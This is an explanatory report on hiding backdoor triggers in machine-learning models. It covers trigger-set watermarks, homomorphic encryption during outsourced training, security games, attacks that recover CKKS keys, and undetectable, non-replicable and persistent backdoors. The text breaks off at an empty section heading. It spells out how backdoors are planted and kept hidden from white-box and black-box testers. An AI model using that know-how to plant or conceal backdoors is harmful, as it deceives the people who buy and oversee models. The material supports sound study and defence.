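# Hiding a Backdoor Trigger from the Party That Trains the Model: Encryption, Security Definitions and Key Size

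## Who hides a trigger from whom, and the cryptography involved

A backdoor trigger is an input, or a pattern added to an input, that makes a machine-learning model give an output someone chose in advance. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. A party that wants a model with a trigger often lacks the computers to train it, and may not trust the party that has them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, lets the first party outsource the training without revealing the trigger.

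In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small network to misread handwritten digits when an image contained a trigger. The images were grey and 28 by 28 pixels, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image in the collection. They added copies of some training images with that pixel lit and the label changed, then trained the network on the mixture. In one run, they changed each label to the next digit, so that the network would read a 3 with the pixel as a 4. The trained network misread 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for the network without a trigger, and gave the planned wrong answer on more than 99% of the images with the pixel.

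A buyer who tests this network on held-out images finds nothing wrong, because none of those images has a lit corner. Anyone with black-box access, who sees only the model's answers, has the same problem. White-box access, which includes the weights, would have helped here, because Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that appeared to serve only to detect the pixel.

### Trigger sets and watermarks

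Unlike the bright pixel, which works on any digit, a trigger set is a fixed, secret collection of inputs with deliberately chosen labels that the model learns to reproduce. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) define a backdoor as a pair (T, T_L), where T is the set of inputs and T_L assigns each of them a label that differs from the true one. A model counts as backdoored if it mislabels at most a small fraction ε of ordinary inputs and gives a label other than the one T_L assigns on at most a fraction ε of T.

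Adi and colleagues wanted such sets for a benign purpose, watermarking. A company that sells a trained model cannot easily prove that a competitor's model is a copy. If the company trained its model on a secret trigger set, it can query the competitor's model on that set and compare the outputs with the set's labels. A ten-class model never trained on the set should match an arbitrary label about one time in ten, so it would match twenty out of twenty by chance about once in 10²⁰ tries, if the guesses are independent. In the formal version, the owner runs three algorithms: KeyGen produces a secret marking key and a public verification key, Mark embeds the watermark, and Verify returns yes or no for a given model.

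A thief could cheat by querying any model on any inputs, writing down its answers and presenting the list as a watermark. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope in that the receiver cannot read the contents and the sender cannot change them afterwards. Current schemes still use commitments. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) derives both the trigger inputs and their random labels from a secret key, and has the owner publish a time-stamped commitment before releasing the model.

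### Two arrangements that are easy to confuse

Several roles recur in this field, and one party may fill more than one of them. The trigger holder knows the trigger. The trainer runs the training computation. The key holder has the decryption key for any encrypted data the parties exchange, which is different from the secret key that determines a trigger. The user feeds inputs to the finished model, and the verifier checks a claim that a model contains a particular trigger.

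This report concerns arrangements in which the trigger holder hides the trigger from the trainer. *Watermarking in Secure Federated Learning* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) describes one. Alice runs a business and wants a model trained on her customers' data. She hires Carol to run the central server, and everyone encrypts what they send to Carol. Alice also takes part in the training and mixes a trigger set into her own share of the data, so Carol unknowingly helps put Alice's watermark into the model. If Eva, one of the customers, later copies the model, Trent, an arbiter whom both sides trust, tests her copy on some of Alice's trigger inputs.

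Most of the theory concerns the reverse case, in which a dishonest trainer hides the trigger from the client. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The provider returns an accurate model but keeps a backdoor key. With the key, it can tell any applicant how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves the loan. Organisations outsource training because they lack expertise or computing power, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. The digit classifier is another example of this case, since Gu and colleagues treat the trainer as the attacker.

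| Role | Hidden from the trainer: the case of Yang and colleagues | Hidden by the trainer: the case of Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger holder | Alice, who owns the model | The training provider |
| Trainer | Carol's server, which sees ciphertexts | The same provider, which sees everything |
| Holder of the decryption key | The clients, Alice among them | None, since the data travel in the clear |
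| User | The clients, and whoever queries Eva's copy | The bank |
| Verifier | Trent, who queries the suspected copy | The bank, which tests the model it bought |

The same mathematics applies to both arrangements because a definition such as (T, T_L) does not depend on who is honest. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds an attack and a watermark from the same component, a signature checker that runs beside the classifier and overrides its answer whenever an input carries a valid digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce these signatures, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. A dishonest trainer can use the checker to control the model, and an owner can use it to prove ownership by giving an auditor a few signed inputs. Both uses are non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help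 anyone without the key to make new ones. A bank that intercepts doctored applications therefore cannot create more of them, and a thief who watches the audit cannot produce further proofs of ownership.

The threat model for a dishonest trainer does not apply to Alice and Carol. A dishonest trainer may change the code, the weights or the random numbers that start the training, and the victim receives the finished model unencrypted. The trigger therefore has to stay hidden when the victim inspects the model, which Goldwasser and colleagues prove possible for certain constructions. Alice controls only her own data and the updates she computes from them. Carol holds ciphertexts, so the encryption hides the trigger from her. Alice may not mind if people know that a watermark exists. In the removal game of Adi and colleagues, the attacker knows both that the watermark exists and the algorithm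 that embedded it.

For the same reason, defences don't transfer from one case to the other. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making the trainer prove that it executed the prescribed algorithm correctly. Such a proof could constrain the bank's provider, but in Alice's case the server could still produce a valid proof, because it does execute the algorithm correctly, on updates that carry the trigger. Similarly, a theorem that the bank cannot detect a backdoor implies nothing about what a server learns during training.

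### Public keys and negligible chances

In a public-key encryption scheme, Alice generates two keys. She publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps the other secret. Nobody should be able to decrypt the messages without the secret key. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares the public key to a padlock that Alice hands out, which anyone can use to lock a box but only she can open.

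The security parameter is a number that sets the length of the keys. It is usually written κ or n in work on backdoors, and often λ in cryptography. The honest parties' algorithms must run in time polynomial in κ. The attacker also gets polynomial time, and the scheme is secure if the attacker's chance of success is negligible, meaning that for every constant k, the chance falls below 1/κᵏ once κ is large enough. For example, 2^(−κ) is negligible because it eventually falls below every such bound, including 1/κ¹⁰ from κ = 59 onwards. The function 1/κ¹⁰ is not negligible, because it never drops below 1/κ¹¹. The definition is this strict so that an attacker who retries a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

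Machine-learning papers use "negligible" more loosely. Yang and colleagues define a good watermark as one that reduces the model's accuracy by a negligible amount in this technical sense, but then report measured losses, which are below 1% in most of their experiments. Those losses are small, but they do not shrink as keys get longer.

Encryption also needs randomness. If encrypting an image always produced the same ciphertext, a trainer who suspected a particular trigger could encrypt it with the public key and look for a match. The standard secrecy definition, IND-CPA, rules this out by requiring that an efficient attacker who chooses two messages cannot tell which one a ciphertext contains.

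### Calculating on ciphertexts: a toy scheme

With ordinary encryption, Carol could only store the data. A homomorphic scheme adds a public procedure, Evaluate, which takes a function and the ciphertexts of some inputs and produces a ciphertext of the function's result. Gentry compares this to a jeweller who locks gold and diamonds in a glovebox, so that a worker can assemble the ring through the gloves but cannot take the materials out. Gentry also requires the resulting ciphertext to be as short and as quick to decrypt as a fresh one. Otherwise the server could return the encrypted inputs with a description of the function and leave the key holder to do the computation.

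A scheme by van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, is simple enough to work by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a random large number q and a random small number r, and compute

c = pq + 2r + m.

Decryption computes (c mod p) mod 2, where c mod p is the signed distance from the nearest multiple of p to c and lies between −p/2 and p/2. If r is small, that distance is 2r + m, which is odd exactly when m is 1.

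Take p = 101. With q = 7 and r = 3, the bit 1 becomes 707 + 6 + 1 = 714. With q = 4 and r = 2, the same bit becomes 404 + 4 + 1 = 409. A server that does not know p can now calculate:

- **Sum:** 714 + 409 = 1123, which is 11 × 101 + 12. Since 12 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, and 1 + 1 is indeed 0 in arithmetic modulo 2.
- **Product:** 714 × 409 = 292026, which is 2891 × 101 + 35. Since 35 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, as 1 × 1 should.

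Addition modulo 2 is the logical operation XOR, and multiplication is AND. Together with the constant 1, they are enough to build any circuit. A scheme that could add and multiply encrypted data without limit could therefore carry out any computation on it, including training a neural network.

This one has a limit on noise, the cryptographers' term for a ciphertext's distance from the nearest multiple of p. Decryption fails once the noise passes p/2, which is 50.5 here. The two fresh ciphertexts have noise 7 and 5. Adding them gave 12, and multiplying them gave 35, which is already close to the limit. If the server adds the product, 292026, to itself, the noise should be 70. But the result, 584052, is only 31 below the next multiple of 101, so its noise is −31. That number is odd, so decryption gives 1 instead of the correct 0.

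The example also shows that homomorphic encryption does not stop the server from changing encrypted data. If the server adds 1 to 714, the resulting 715 decrypts to 0, so the server has flipped a bit that it cannot read. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that such schemes need a semi-honest server, one that follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it sees.

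Numbers this small give no security, because an attacker could try each of the 32 odd seven-bit numbers as p. At full size, the scheme relies on the difficulty of the approximate common divisor problem, which is to find a hidden number p given many numbers that each lie close to a multiple of it. Gentry's illustrative sizes are κ bits of noise, κ² bits for p and κ⁵ bits for q. With κ = 100, these give a key of 10,000 bits and more than a gigabyte of ciphertext for every encrypted bit. These sizes allow roughly a hundred ciphertexts to be multiplied together before the noise grows as long as the key, since each factor contributes about 100 bits of noise.

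So far, whoever encrypts must know p. To make the scheme public-key, the key holder publishes a long list of encryptions of zero. Anyone can then encrypt the bit m by adding together m, a random selection from the list and a little fresh noise, because adding encryptions of zero leaves the bit unchanged.

### Additive, levelled and fully homomorphic schemes

Many older schemes allow only one operation on encrypted numbers. *Secure Distributed Learning for CAVs* (2025) gives the example of RSA, which lets a server multiply encrypted numbers but not add them. Additive schemes such as Paillier's allow addition instead, which is enough for a server that only sums contributions. The integer scheme above is "somewhat homomorphic", meaning it allows both, but only for a limited number of operations.

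In a levelled scheme, the user decides in advance how many successive multiplications the calculation needs and chooses parameters large enough to handle the resulting noise. Allowing more successive multiplications makes the ciphertexts larger and computation on them slower. A fully homomorphic scheme removes the limit by bootstrapping. The server receives the secret key in encrypted form and uses it to run the decryption algorithm on a noisy ciphertext under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same value with less noise, so the calculation can continue. Researchers proposed the idea of fully homomorphic encryption in 1978. Gentry produced the first such scheme in 2009, after showing that a scheme can be made fully homomorphic if it can evaluate slightly more than its own decryption algorithm.

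Weights and gradients in machine learning are real numbers, which are awkward to handle as bits. The CKKS scheme, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, works on real numbers directly. It packs a vector of them into one ciphertext, in positions called slots, and a single operation adds or multiplies all slots at once. The server can also rotate the vector to combine numbers from different slots. The results are approximate, but neural networks usually tolerate this. After each multiplication, a step called rescaling brings the numbers back to a manageable size and uses up one of the ciphertext's limited number of levels.

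Researchers sometimes call CKKS levelled and sometimes fully homomorphic. *ReBoot* (2025), which trains deep networks on encrypted data, calls it levelled. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), which applies it to an eight-billion-parameter language model, calls it fully homomorphic. Both terms are used because the original scheme was levelled and researchers later added a bootstrapping procedure, which restores the level budget but adds considerable delay and some further error. The security of CKKS rests on a lattice problem called ring learning with errors, rather than on common divisors.

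### Federated learning and the holders of the key

Alice's project uses federated learning, in which many clients train one model without pooling their data. In each round, the server sends every client the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and sends back the new weights, or just the changes. The server then averages these updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. If one client has 300 examples and another has 100, the server adds three quarters of the first update to one quarter of the second. This averaging needs only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so even a limited homomorphic scheme can perform it on ciphertexts.

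In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption for Cardiovascular Disease*, Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026) ran such a system on the health records of 660,427 people, divided among clients for four Swedish counties. The clients encrypted their updates with CKKS, the server combined the ciphertexts, and the clients decrypted the result. The models predicted about as well as models trained on the pooled records but needed more computation, most noticeably for the neural network. That network had only 66 parameters, so the study is better evidence that this division of labour works than that it scales to larger models.

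How well encryption hides a trigger depends largely on who holds the decryption key. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two published designs. In one, all clients share a single secret key, so any client can expose everyone's updates by colluding with the server. In the other, each client holds a share of the key, and all of them must cooperate to decrypt a ciphertext. In both designs, the protection ends once the model is decrypted. Alice's fellow clients receive the combined model in readable form, so Eva, who is one of them, has the watermark somewhere in the weights on her own machine, while Carol's server has only ciphertexts.

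## What it means for a trigger to be hidden

Because Carol and Eva see different things, each would attack Alice's trigger differently. Cryptographers define each kind of secrecy as a game between an attacker and a challenger, an honest referee who holds the keys. The rules specify what the attacker sees and how the attacker wins. A scheme meets the definition if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

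### The IND-CPA game

IND-CPA stands for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, write the game for a homomorphic scheme in four steps:

1. The challenger generates a secret key, a public key and an evaluation key, which is the extra public material a server needs to calculate on ciphertexts.
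2. The attacker receives the public key and the evaluation key, and names two messages, x₀ and x₁.
3. The challenger encrypts x_b, where b is a bit unknown to the attacker, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The attacker answers 0 or 1 as its guess of b.

The attacker's advantage is the difference between the probability that it answers 1 when b is 1 and the probability that it answers 1 when b is 0. The scheme is IND-CPA secure if this difference is negligible in the security parameter κ for every efficient attacker. An attacker that always answers 1 has advantage 0, and one that can decrypt has advantage 1. If b comes from a fair coin, an attacker with advantage 0.2 guesses correctly 60% of the time. Some papers, such as *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026), instead measure how far the probability of a correct guess is from one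 half, which would make this advantage 0.1. The factor of two does not affect whether an advantage is negligible.

IND-CPA lets the attacker choose the messages, so it covers attackers who already know most of what the victim will encrypt, or who can influence it. It is equivalent to semantic security, which means that an efficient attacker can work out nothing about a message from its ciphertext that it couldn't have worked out without the ciphertext.

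### A game about triggers

The version of this game for triggers uses two training sets in place of the two messages. Carol's server chooses D₀ and D₁, which contain the same number n of examples in the same format and differ only in the trigger. The challenger encrypts every example of D_b separately and sends the n ciphertexts to the server. The server trains on them, or does any other efficient calculation, and then guesses b.

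Suppose D₁ is a collection of digit images in which 600 have a lit corner pixel and a changed label, and D₀ is the same collection without those changes. To win with this pair, the server must tell whether there is a trigger at all. If it instead names two sets with different triggers, one lighting the bottom right pixel and the other the top left, it must tell which trigger Alice used. Encryption that defeats the server on every such pair hides both the trigger and its presence. The game is harder for Alice than the real situation, where Carol isn't given two candidates to choose from.

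Training on the ciphertexts doesn't help the server learn the trigger. Evaluate uses only public material, so the attacker in the IND-CPA game could run it too, and the resulting model is still encrypted.

### The hybrid argument

IND-CPA security is defined for one ciphertext, but the server receives n of them. Cryptographers extend the guarantee to n ciphertexts with a hybrid argument. The derivation below applies that standard argument to triggers and is not a theorem quoted from the literature on backdoors.

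Imagine a sequence of lists H₀, H₁, …, H_n. In H_i, the first i ciphertexts contain examples from D₁ and the rest contain examples from D₀. H₀ is therefore an encryption of D₀, and H_n is an encryption of D₁. Let p_i be the probability that the server answers 1 when it receives H_i. Its advantage in the trigger game is |p_n − p₀|, and this can't exceed the sum of the steps in between:

|p_n − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |p_n − p_(n−1)|.

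Neighbouring lists differ in a single ciphertext, so each step corresponds to one IND-CPA game. To see this, build an IND-CPA attacker out of the server's strategy:

1. The attacker receives the public keys and runs the server's strategy until it names D₀ and D₁.
2. It submits the i-th example of each set as its two messages and receives one ciphertext.
3. It encrypts the other n − 1 examples itself with the public key, taking those before position i from D₁ and those after it from D₀.
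4. It gives the full list to the server's strategy and repeats whatever answer comes back.

If the challenger encrypted the example from D₀, the list is exactly H_(i−1), and otherwise it is exactly H_i. The attacker's advantage is therefore |p_i − p_(i−1)|. Write ε for the largest advantage that any attacker with comparable computing time can have against a single ciphertext. Each of the n steps is at most ε, so

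advantage in the trigger game ≤ n × ε.

With 60,000 ciphertexts and ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is about 2⁻¹¹², or roughly 2 in 10³⁴. It can be tightened, because wherever D₀ and D₁ contain the same example, the neighbouring lists have the same distribution and that step adds nothing to the bound. If only 600 examples differ, the bound falls to about 2⁻¹¹⁹. Both figures depend on ε being this small, which nobody has proved and which rests on the assumption that the underlying lattice problem is hard.

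### Why the model has to stay encrypted

If the server also received the trained model in readable form, it could win immediately by querying the model on a few digits with a lit corner, because the server named both candidate triggers.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. In the game they analyse, the attacker picks n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the last one. The challenger adds one of the candidates, trains the model, and gives it to the attacker in readable form. The attacker then guesses which candidate the challenger added.

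Villa and colleagues' proof is another hybrid argument. They start with a training set of n cat and dog pictures and swap the labels one at a time until every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat". If no attacker can detect any single swap with probability above 1/2 + ε, then the first and last models must behave almost alike, even though they should give opposite answers. They conclude that such a classifier is right with probability at most 1/2 + nε, assuming the training algorithm treats the two category names alike.

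For a classifier that is right 99% of the time after training on 60,000 examples, ε must be at least 0.49/60,000, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶. This is far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, so a useful model can't conceal each of its training examples as well as encryption does. Villa and colleagues regard protecting every example as overkill in practice. Because of this limit, a definition of trigger secrecy for readable models can't let the attacker name the candidates. The trigger has to come from a key that the attacker doesn't know.

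### Data sizes and dishonest servers

The two training sets in the game have equal size because encryption doesn't hide how much data Alice sends. If she adds 100 trigger images to 60,000 ordinary ones, Carol's server receives 60,100 ciphertexts. If Carol knows how many ordinary images to expect, she can infer how many images Alice added. Alice can avoid this by replacing ordinary images instead of adding to them, or by padding the collection to a fixed size. Carol also knows the layout of the network and the number of training steps, because her server needs both to train the network.

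The game doesn't cover a server that departs from the protocol and watches what happens, which cryptographers call malicious rather than semi-honest. IND-CPA holds no matter how the server processes its ciphertexts, so tampering alone doesn't reveal the trigger. Tampering becomes dangerous when the server can observe how Alice reacts to the result.

Suppose the scheme encrypts single bits, and the server wants to know whether a certain pixel, m, is 0 or 1. It multiplies the pixel's ciphertext by encryptions of random bits and adds the products to the encrypted model. If m is 0, all the products are 0 and the model decrypts normally. If m is 1, the random bits scramble the model and Alice complains. The server learns the pixel from whether she complains, and it can repeat the attack on other pixels. A malicious server can also leave out Alice's data, in which case the trigger stays secret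 but never gets into the model.

### Attackers who can request decryptions

Alice's complaint gave the server a little information about a decryption. The strongest standard definition, called CCA2 or security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, allows the attacker far more. It may have any ciphertext except the challenge decrypted, both before and after it receives the challenge.

No homomorphic scheme can meet this definition. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to the ciphertext 714 flipped the bit inside it. If 714 is the challenge, the attacker can ask for the decryption of 715, which the rules allow, and flip the bit it gets back. CCA2 requires that no one can alter a ciphertext in a predictable way, which is exactly what a homomorphic scheme is designed to allow.

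CCA1 is a weaker definition, in which the attacker may request decryptions only before it receives the challenge. Brzuska, Canard and colleagues note in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE* (2025) that four homomorphic schemes in practical use, BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE, fail even this. The toy scheme fails it too, because decryption requests reveal the key. A number below p/2 is closer to 0 than to any other multiple of p, so it decrypts to 0 if it is even and to 1 if it is odd. With p = 101, the number 50 decrypts to 0. But 51 also decrypts to 0, because it is 50 below 101 and 50 is even. From these two results, the attacker learns that p/2 lies between 50 and 51, so p = 101. By halving the range with each request, it could find a 10,000-bit key in about 10,000 requests.

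Manulis and Nguyen have proposed vCCA, a security definition that is stronger than CCA1, weaker than CCA2, and achievable by homomorphic schemes. In their constructions, each ciphertext submitted for decryption comes with a proof that it is the correct result of a computation on properly encrypted inputs, and the key holder rejects any ciphertext without a valid proof. This would stop the trick with the scrambled model, provided that Alice accepts proofs only for the training computation she ordered. Brzuska and colleagues extend the definition to approximate schemes such as CKKS. They warn that the general constructions may be inefficient, although versions for restricted kinds of computation may be feasible.

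### CKKS and shared results

With CKKS, even a semi-honest server can be a threat if it sees decrypted results. In an exact scheme, an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can work out the result, so the attacker learns nothing new from the decryption. CKKS instead returns m + e, where m is the result and e is a small error left over from encryption and calculation. Li and Micciancio showed that an attacker can use this output to recover the secret key.

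A version with single numbers, calculated modulo 97, shows how. Let the secret key be s = 5. To encrypt m = 40, choose a random number a = 20 and a small error e = 2, and compute

b = m + e − a·s = 42 − 100 = −58, which is 39 modulo 97.

The ciphertext is the pair (a, b) = (20, 39). Decryption computes b + a·s = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. An attacker who sees the ciphertext and the number 42 knows that 20·s = 42 − 39 = 3 modulo 97, so s must be 5.

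An exact scheme could allow only multiples of ten as messages and round 42 to 40 before releasing it. The attacker's equation would then be 20·s = 1, which gives the wrong key, 34. In this small example, the attacker could still try a few possible errors, or every key. A real key has thousands of coefficients, so there are far too many combinations to try. But an attacker who knows the errors can solve the equations with ordinary linear algebra.

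Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five libraries: HEAAN, RNS-HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. They ran typical computations such as means, variances and approximations of the logistic function, and recovered keys within seconds even at large security parameters. The libraries had no bug, and CKKS satisfies IND-CPA, but that definition doesn't cover this attack because the attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees a decryption.

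Their example is a cloud service that computes statistics on encrypted records from several hospitals and sends the decrypted answers to an investigator. Even an answer that reveals nothing about any patient might expose the key to the whole database. Alice runs a similar risk if Carol's server trains her model under CKKS and Alice then publishes the weights at full precision, because Carol then has both the encrypted model and its decryption. If the attack succeeds, Carol can decrypt the training data she kept, including the trigger.

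Li and Micciancio's stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, adds decryption to the game. As *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes it, the challenger keeps a table in which each row holds a ciphertext and two plaintexts, one for b = 0 and one for b = 1. The attacker can add rows by submitting new pairs of messages or by applying a function to existing rows. It can request a decryption only where the two plaintexts agree, since any other answer could reveal b immediately. The definition is equivalent to IND-CPA for exact schemes and stronger for approximate ones.

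IND-CPA-D rules out leaks through the errors, but it doesn't cover what a readable model's weights reveal about the trigger. In the trigger game, the model trained on D₀ differs from the one trained on D₁, so the challenger would refuse to decrypt either.

The hybrid argument also fails for approximate schemes under IND-CPA-D. Suppose two ciphertexts contain 0 and 1 if b = 0, and 1 and 0 if b = 1. Their sum is 1 in both cases, so the attacker may see it decrypted. In the argument's intermediate list, both ciphertexts contain 1, so the sum is 2. With an exact scheme, the attacker constructed in the argument could supply the expected answer, 1, without decrypting, but with CKKS it would also have to imitate an error that it can't compute. Brzuska and colleagues prove that, for approximate schemes, security with many challenge pairs is strictly stronger than security with one. The bound n ×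 ε therefore doesn't apply, and a designer has to prove security for many ciphertexts directly.

### Repairing CKKS

*Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responds to an early version of the attack by discussing which applications it affects and how the libraries could mitigate it. The usual fix is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds enough fresh random noise to a decrypted result to hide the revealing error. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) shows how to strengthen any approximate scheme that satisfies IND-CPA. It uses differential privacy, which measures how much a noisy output reveals about its inputs.

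More noise makes the result less accurate, so later work tries to add less. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) does this by relying on a variant of the learning-with-errors problem.

The number of decryptions matters too, because an attacker who gets the same result repeatedly can average the noise away. For every k, Li and Micciancio show that some approximate schemes are secure for k decryptions and completely insecure for k + 1. Bossuat, Costache and colleagues, in *Practical q-IND-CPA-D-Secure Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), therefore set a limit of q decryptions. This limit can be close to normal use. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for adapting models under encryption, adds noise eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext. With ten parties sharing the decryption, it estimates that about 500,000 repeated queries would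 threaten the key, which is of the same order as the system's own query budgets.

The security of noise flooding also depends on the computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers have circumvented it when the parameters were right for one computation but the parties ran another. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, 2024) gives guidelines for matching the parameters to the application. Brzuska and colleagues point to recent work showing that exact schemes also fail IND-CPA-D if decryption errors happen with more than negligible probability. The toy scheme made such an error when its noise grew too large.

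Not everyone uses the repairs. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, an explanation from the maintainers of an open-source encryption library, presents added noise and rounding as countermeasures. But *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* uses the library's default CKKS mode and claims no IND-CPA-D security. That is reasonable if the server never sees decrypted results. But someone who plans to publish a model trained in this mode can't rely on IND-CPA alone.

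### Undetectability

Encryption offers no protection against someone who can read the weights, such as Eva or, in the reverse case, the bank that bought a loan classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues define what can remain hidden from such a person. They wrote their definitions for the bank's case, but the definitions apply equally to an owner and a thief.

A backdoor in their sense consists of two efficient algorithms. Backdoor is a training algorithm that returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a set distance γ of x such that

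h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The labels are 1 and −1, so the minus sign flips the decision. Unlike a fixed trigger set, Activate can produce a triggered version of any input in a specified set.

Undetectability compares Backdoor with an honest training algorithm, Train. A tester receives a model that came from one of the two and tries to tell which. The tester may know how both algorithms work, but not the key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution, no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three versions by what the tester can see:

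- **White-box undetectability:** the tester receives the complete description of the model, including all weights and connections.
- **Black-box undetectability:** the tester can submit any inputs it likes and see the answers, but cannot look inside.
- **Statistic-access undetectability:** the tester sees only averages over the data distribution, such as the error rate, and these differ by at most a set amount ε.

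The digit classifier with the lit pixel shows the difference between the last two. Its trigger is hidden from ordinary test images but not from an efficient tester with black-box access. The classifier's error rate barely differed from the clean network's, so a tester who sees only averages has no reason to suspect it. But a tester who knows the general method can light each of the 784 pixels in turn on some ordinary digits. When the lit pixel reaches the bottom right corner, nearly every answer changes.

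In these definitions, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the access of the client who looks for the backdoor. Security papers often use the same words for the attacker's access. Villa and colleagues divide the attacker's access into four capabilities: seeing the trained model, querying it, inserting data during training, and inserting material when the model is in use. A semi-honest server that holds only ciphertexts has none of these capabilities. Eva can see the trained model and query her copy as often as she likes.

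### Non-replicability and persistence

A backdoor can be undetectable but easy to copy once someone has seen it work. Non-replicability rules out this kind of copying. Goldwasser and colleagues define it by comparing two attackers, one that receives only the model and one that may also ask for triggered versions of polynomially many inputs of its choice. Both try to produce two inputs within γ of each other for which the model gives different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every attacker with examples, there is an attacker without them whose chance of success is lower by at most a negligible amount.

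The definition compares attackers who have triggered examples with attackers who don't, because a model may have weaknesses that nobody planted. Many ordinary classifiers change their answer after a small, carefully chosen change to the input. It might be impossible to prevent attackers from finding any such input, so the definition requires only that triggered examples don't help them find one.

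The rules also have to stop the attacker from reusing an example. Suppose the attacker asks for a triggered version of x₁ and receives x₁′. It could then pair x₁′ with a different ordinary input close to x₁′ and claim a new success. The rules therefore forbid the attacker from submitting any triggered input it received.

Persistence concerns what happens when the client trains the model further. A network with weights w is persistent for a loss function ℓ, the measure of error that training reduces, if

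∇ℓ(w) = 0.

Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to this gradient, so if the gradient is zero, the weights stay the same no matter how many steps are taken. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. They take a majority vote of three copies of the network, so a small change to any single weight never alters the output.

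This kind of durability covers only gradient descent. It does not cover, for example, a client who deletes neurons or adds noise to all the weights at once. It can also undermine undetectability, because a client who finds that further training never changes any weights has good reason to be suspicious.

### A secret trigger whose presence is obvious

The signature checker, which overrides the classifier whenever an input carries a valid signature, shows that a trigger can stay secret even when the backdoor is detectable. Queries don't expose the backdoor, since finding an input that behaves differently would mean forging a signature. But an engineer who reads the network's description may well recognise the checking procedure and the public key inside it. The engineer would then know that the model has a backdoor and roughly how it works, but still couldn't produce a triggered input, even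 after seeing other people's.

Another of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors has the opposite properties. It affects a particular kind of network with random first-layer weights, and under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient tester can detect it, even one that can see every weight. But Activate adds the key bk to the input, so x′ = x + bk. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract to get bk, then use it to trigger the backdoor on any other input. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

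A signature checker is often good enough for a watermark, as long as nobody can find the trigger inputs or make new ones from those Alice reveals. She still has to worry about removal, because an engineer who recognises the checker can cut it out. The trigger game gives her stronger protection against Carol's server because it hides even the presence of a trigger, but only while the data and the model stay encrypted.

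| Definition | Who attacks | What they see | What they must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Anyone without the secret key | The public keys and one ciphertext | Tell which of two chosen messages it contains |
| Trigger game | The trainer | The public keys and n encrypted examples | Tell which of two chosen training sets they contain |
| CCA2 | Anyone who can obtain decryptions | As for IND-CPA, plus decryptions of every ciphertext except the challenge | Tell which of two chosen messages the challenge contains |
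| IND-CPA-D | A semi-honest party who sees results | Ciphertexts, plus decryptions of results that are the same in both cases | Tell which message of each chosen pair the challenger encrypted |
| Training-data game of Villa and colleagues | Someone who knows all the training data but one example | The readable model | Tell which of two candidates completed the training set |
| Black-box undetectability | The client, or a thief | The model's answers to any queries | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one |
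| White-box undetectability | The client, or a thief | The full description of the model | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one |
| Non-replicability | An observer of triggered inputs | The model and triggered versions of chosen inputs | Make a new triggered input more easily than someone without those examples |
| Persistence | A client who trains the model further | The weights and a loss function | Change the weights by gradient descent |

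## Training on encrypted data and encrypted updates

In the trigger game, we assumed that Carol's server could train a model on ciphertexts it can't decrypt. A model with two weights is small enough to show by hand how this works.

### One step with two weights

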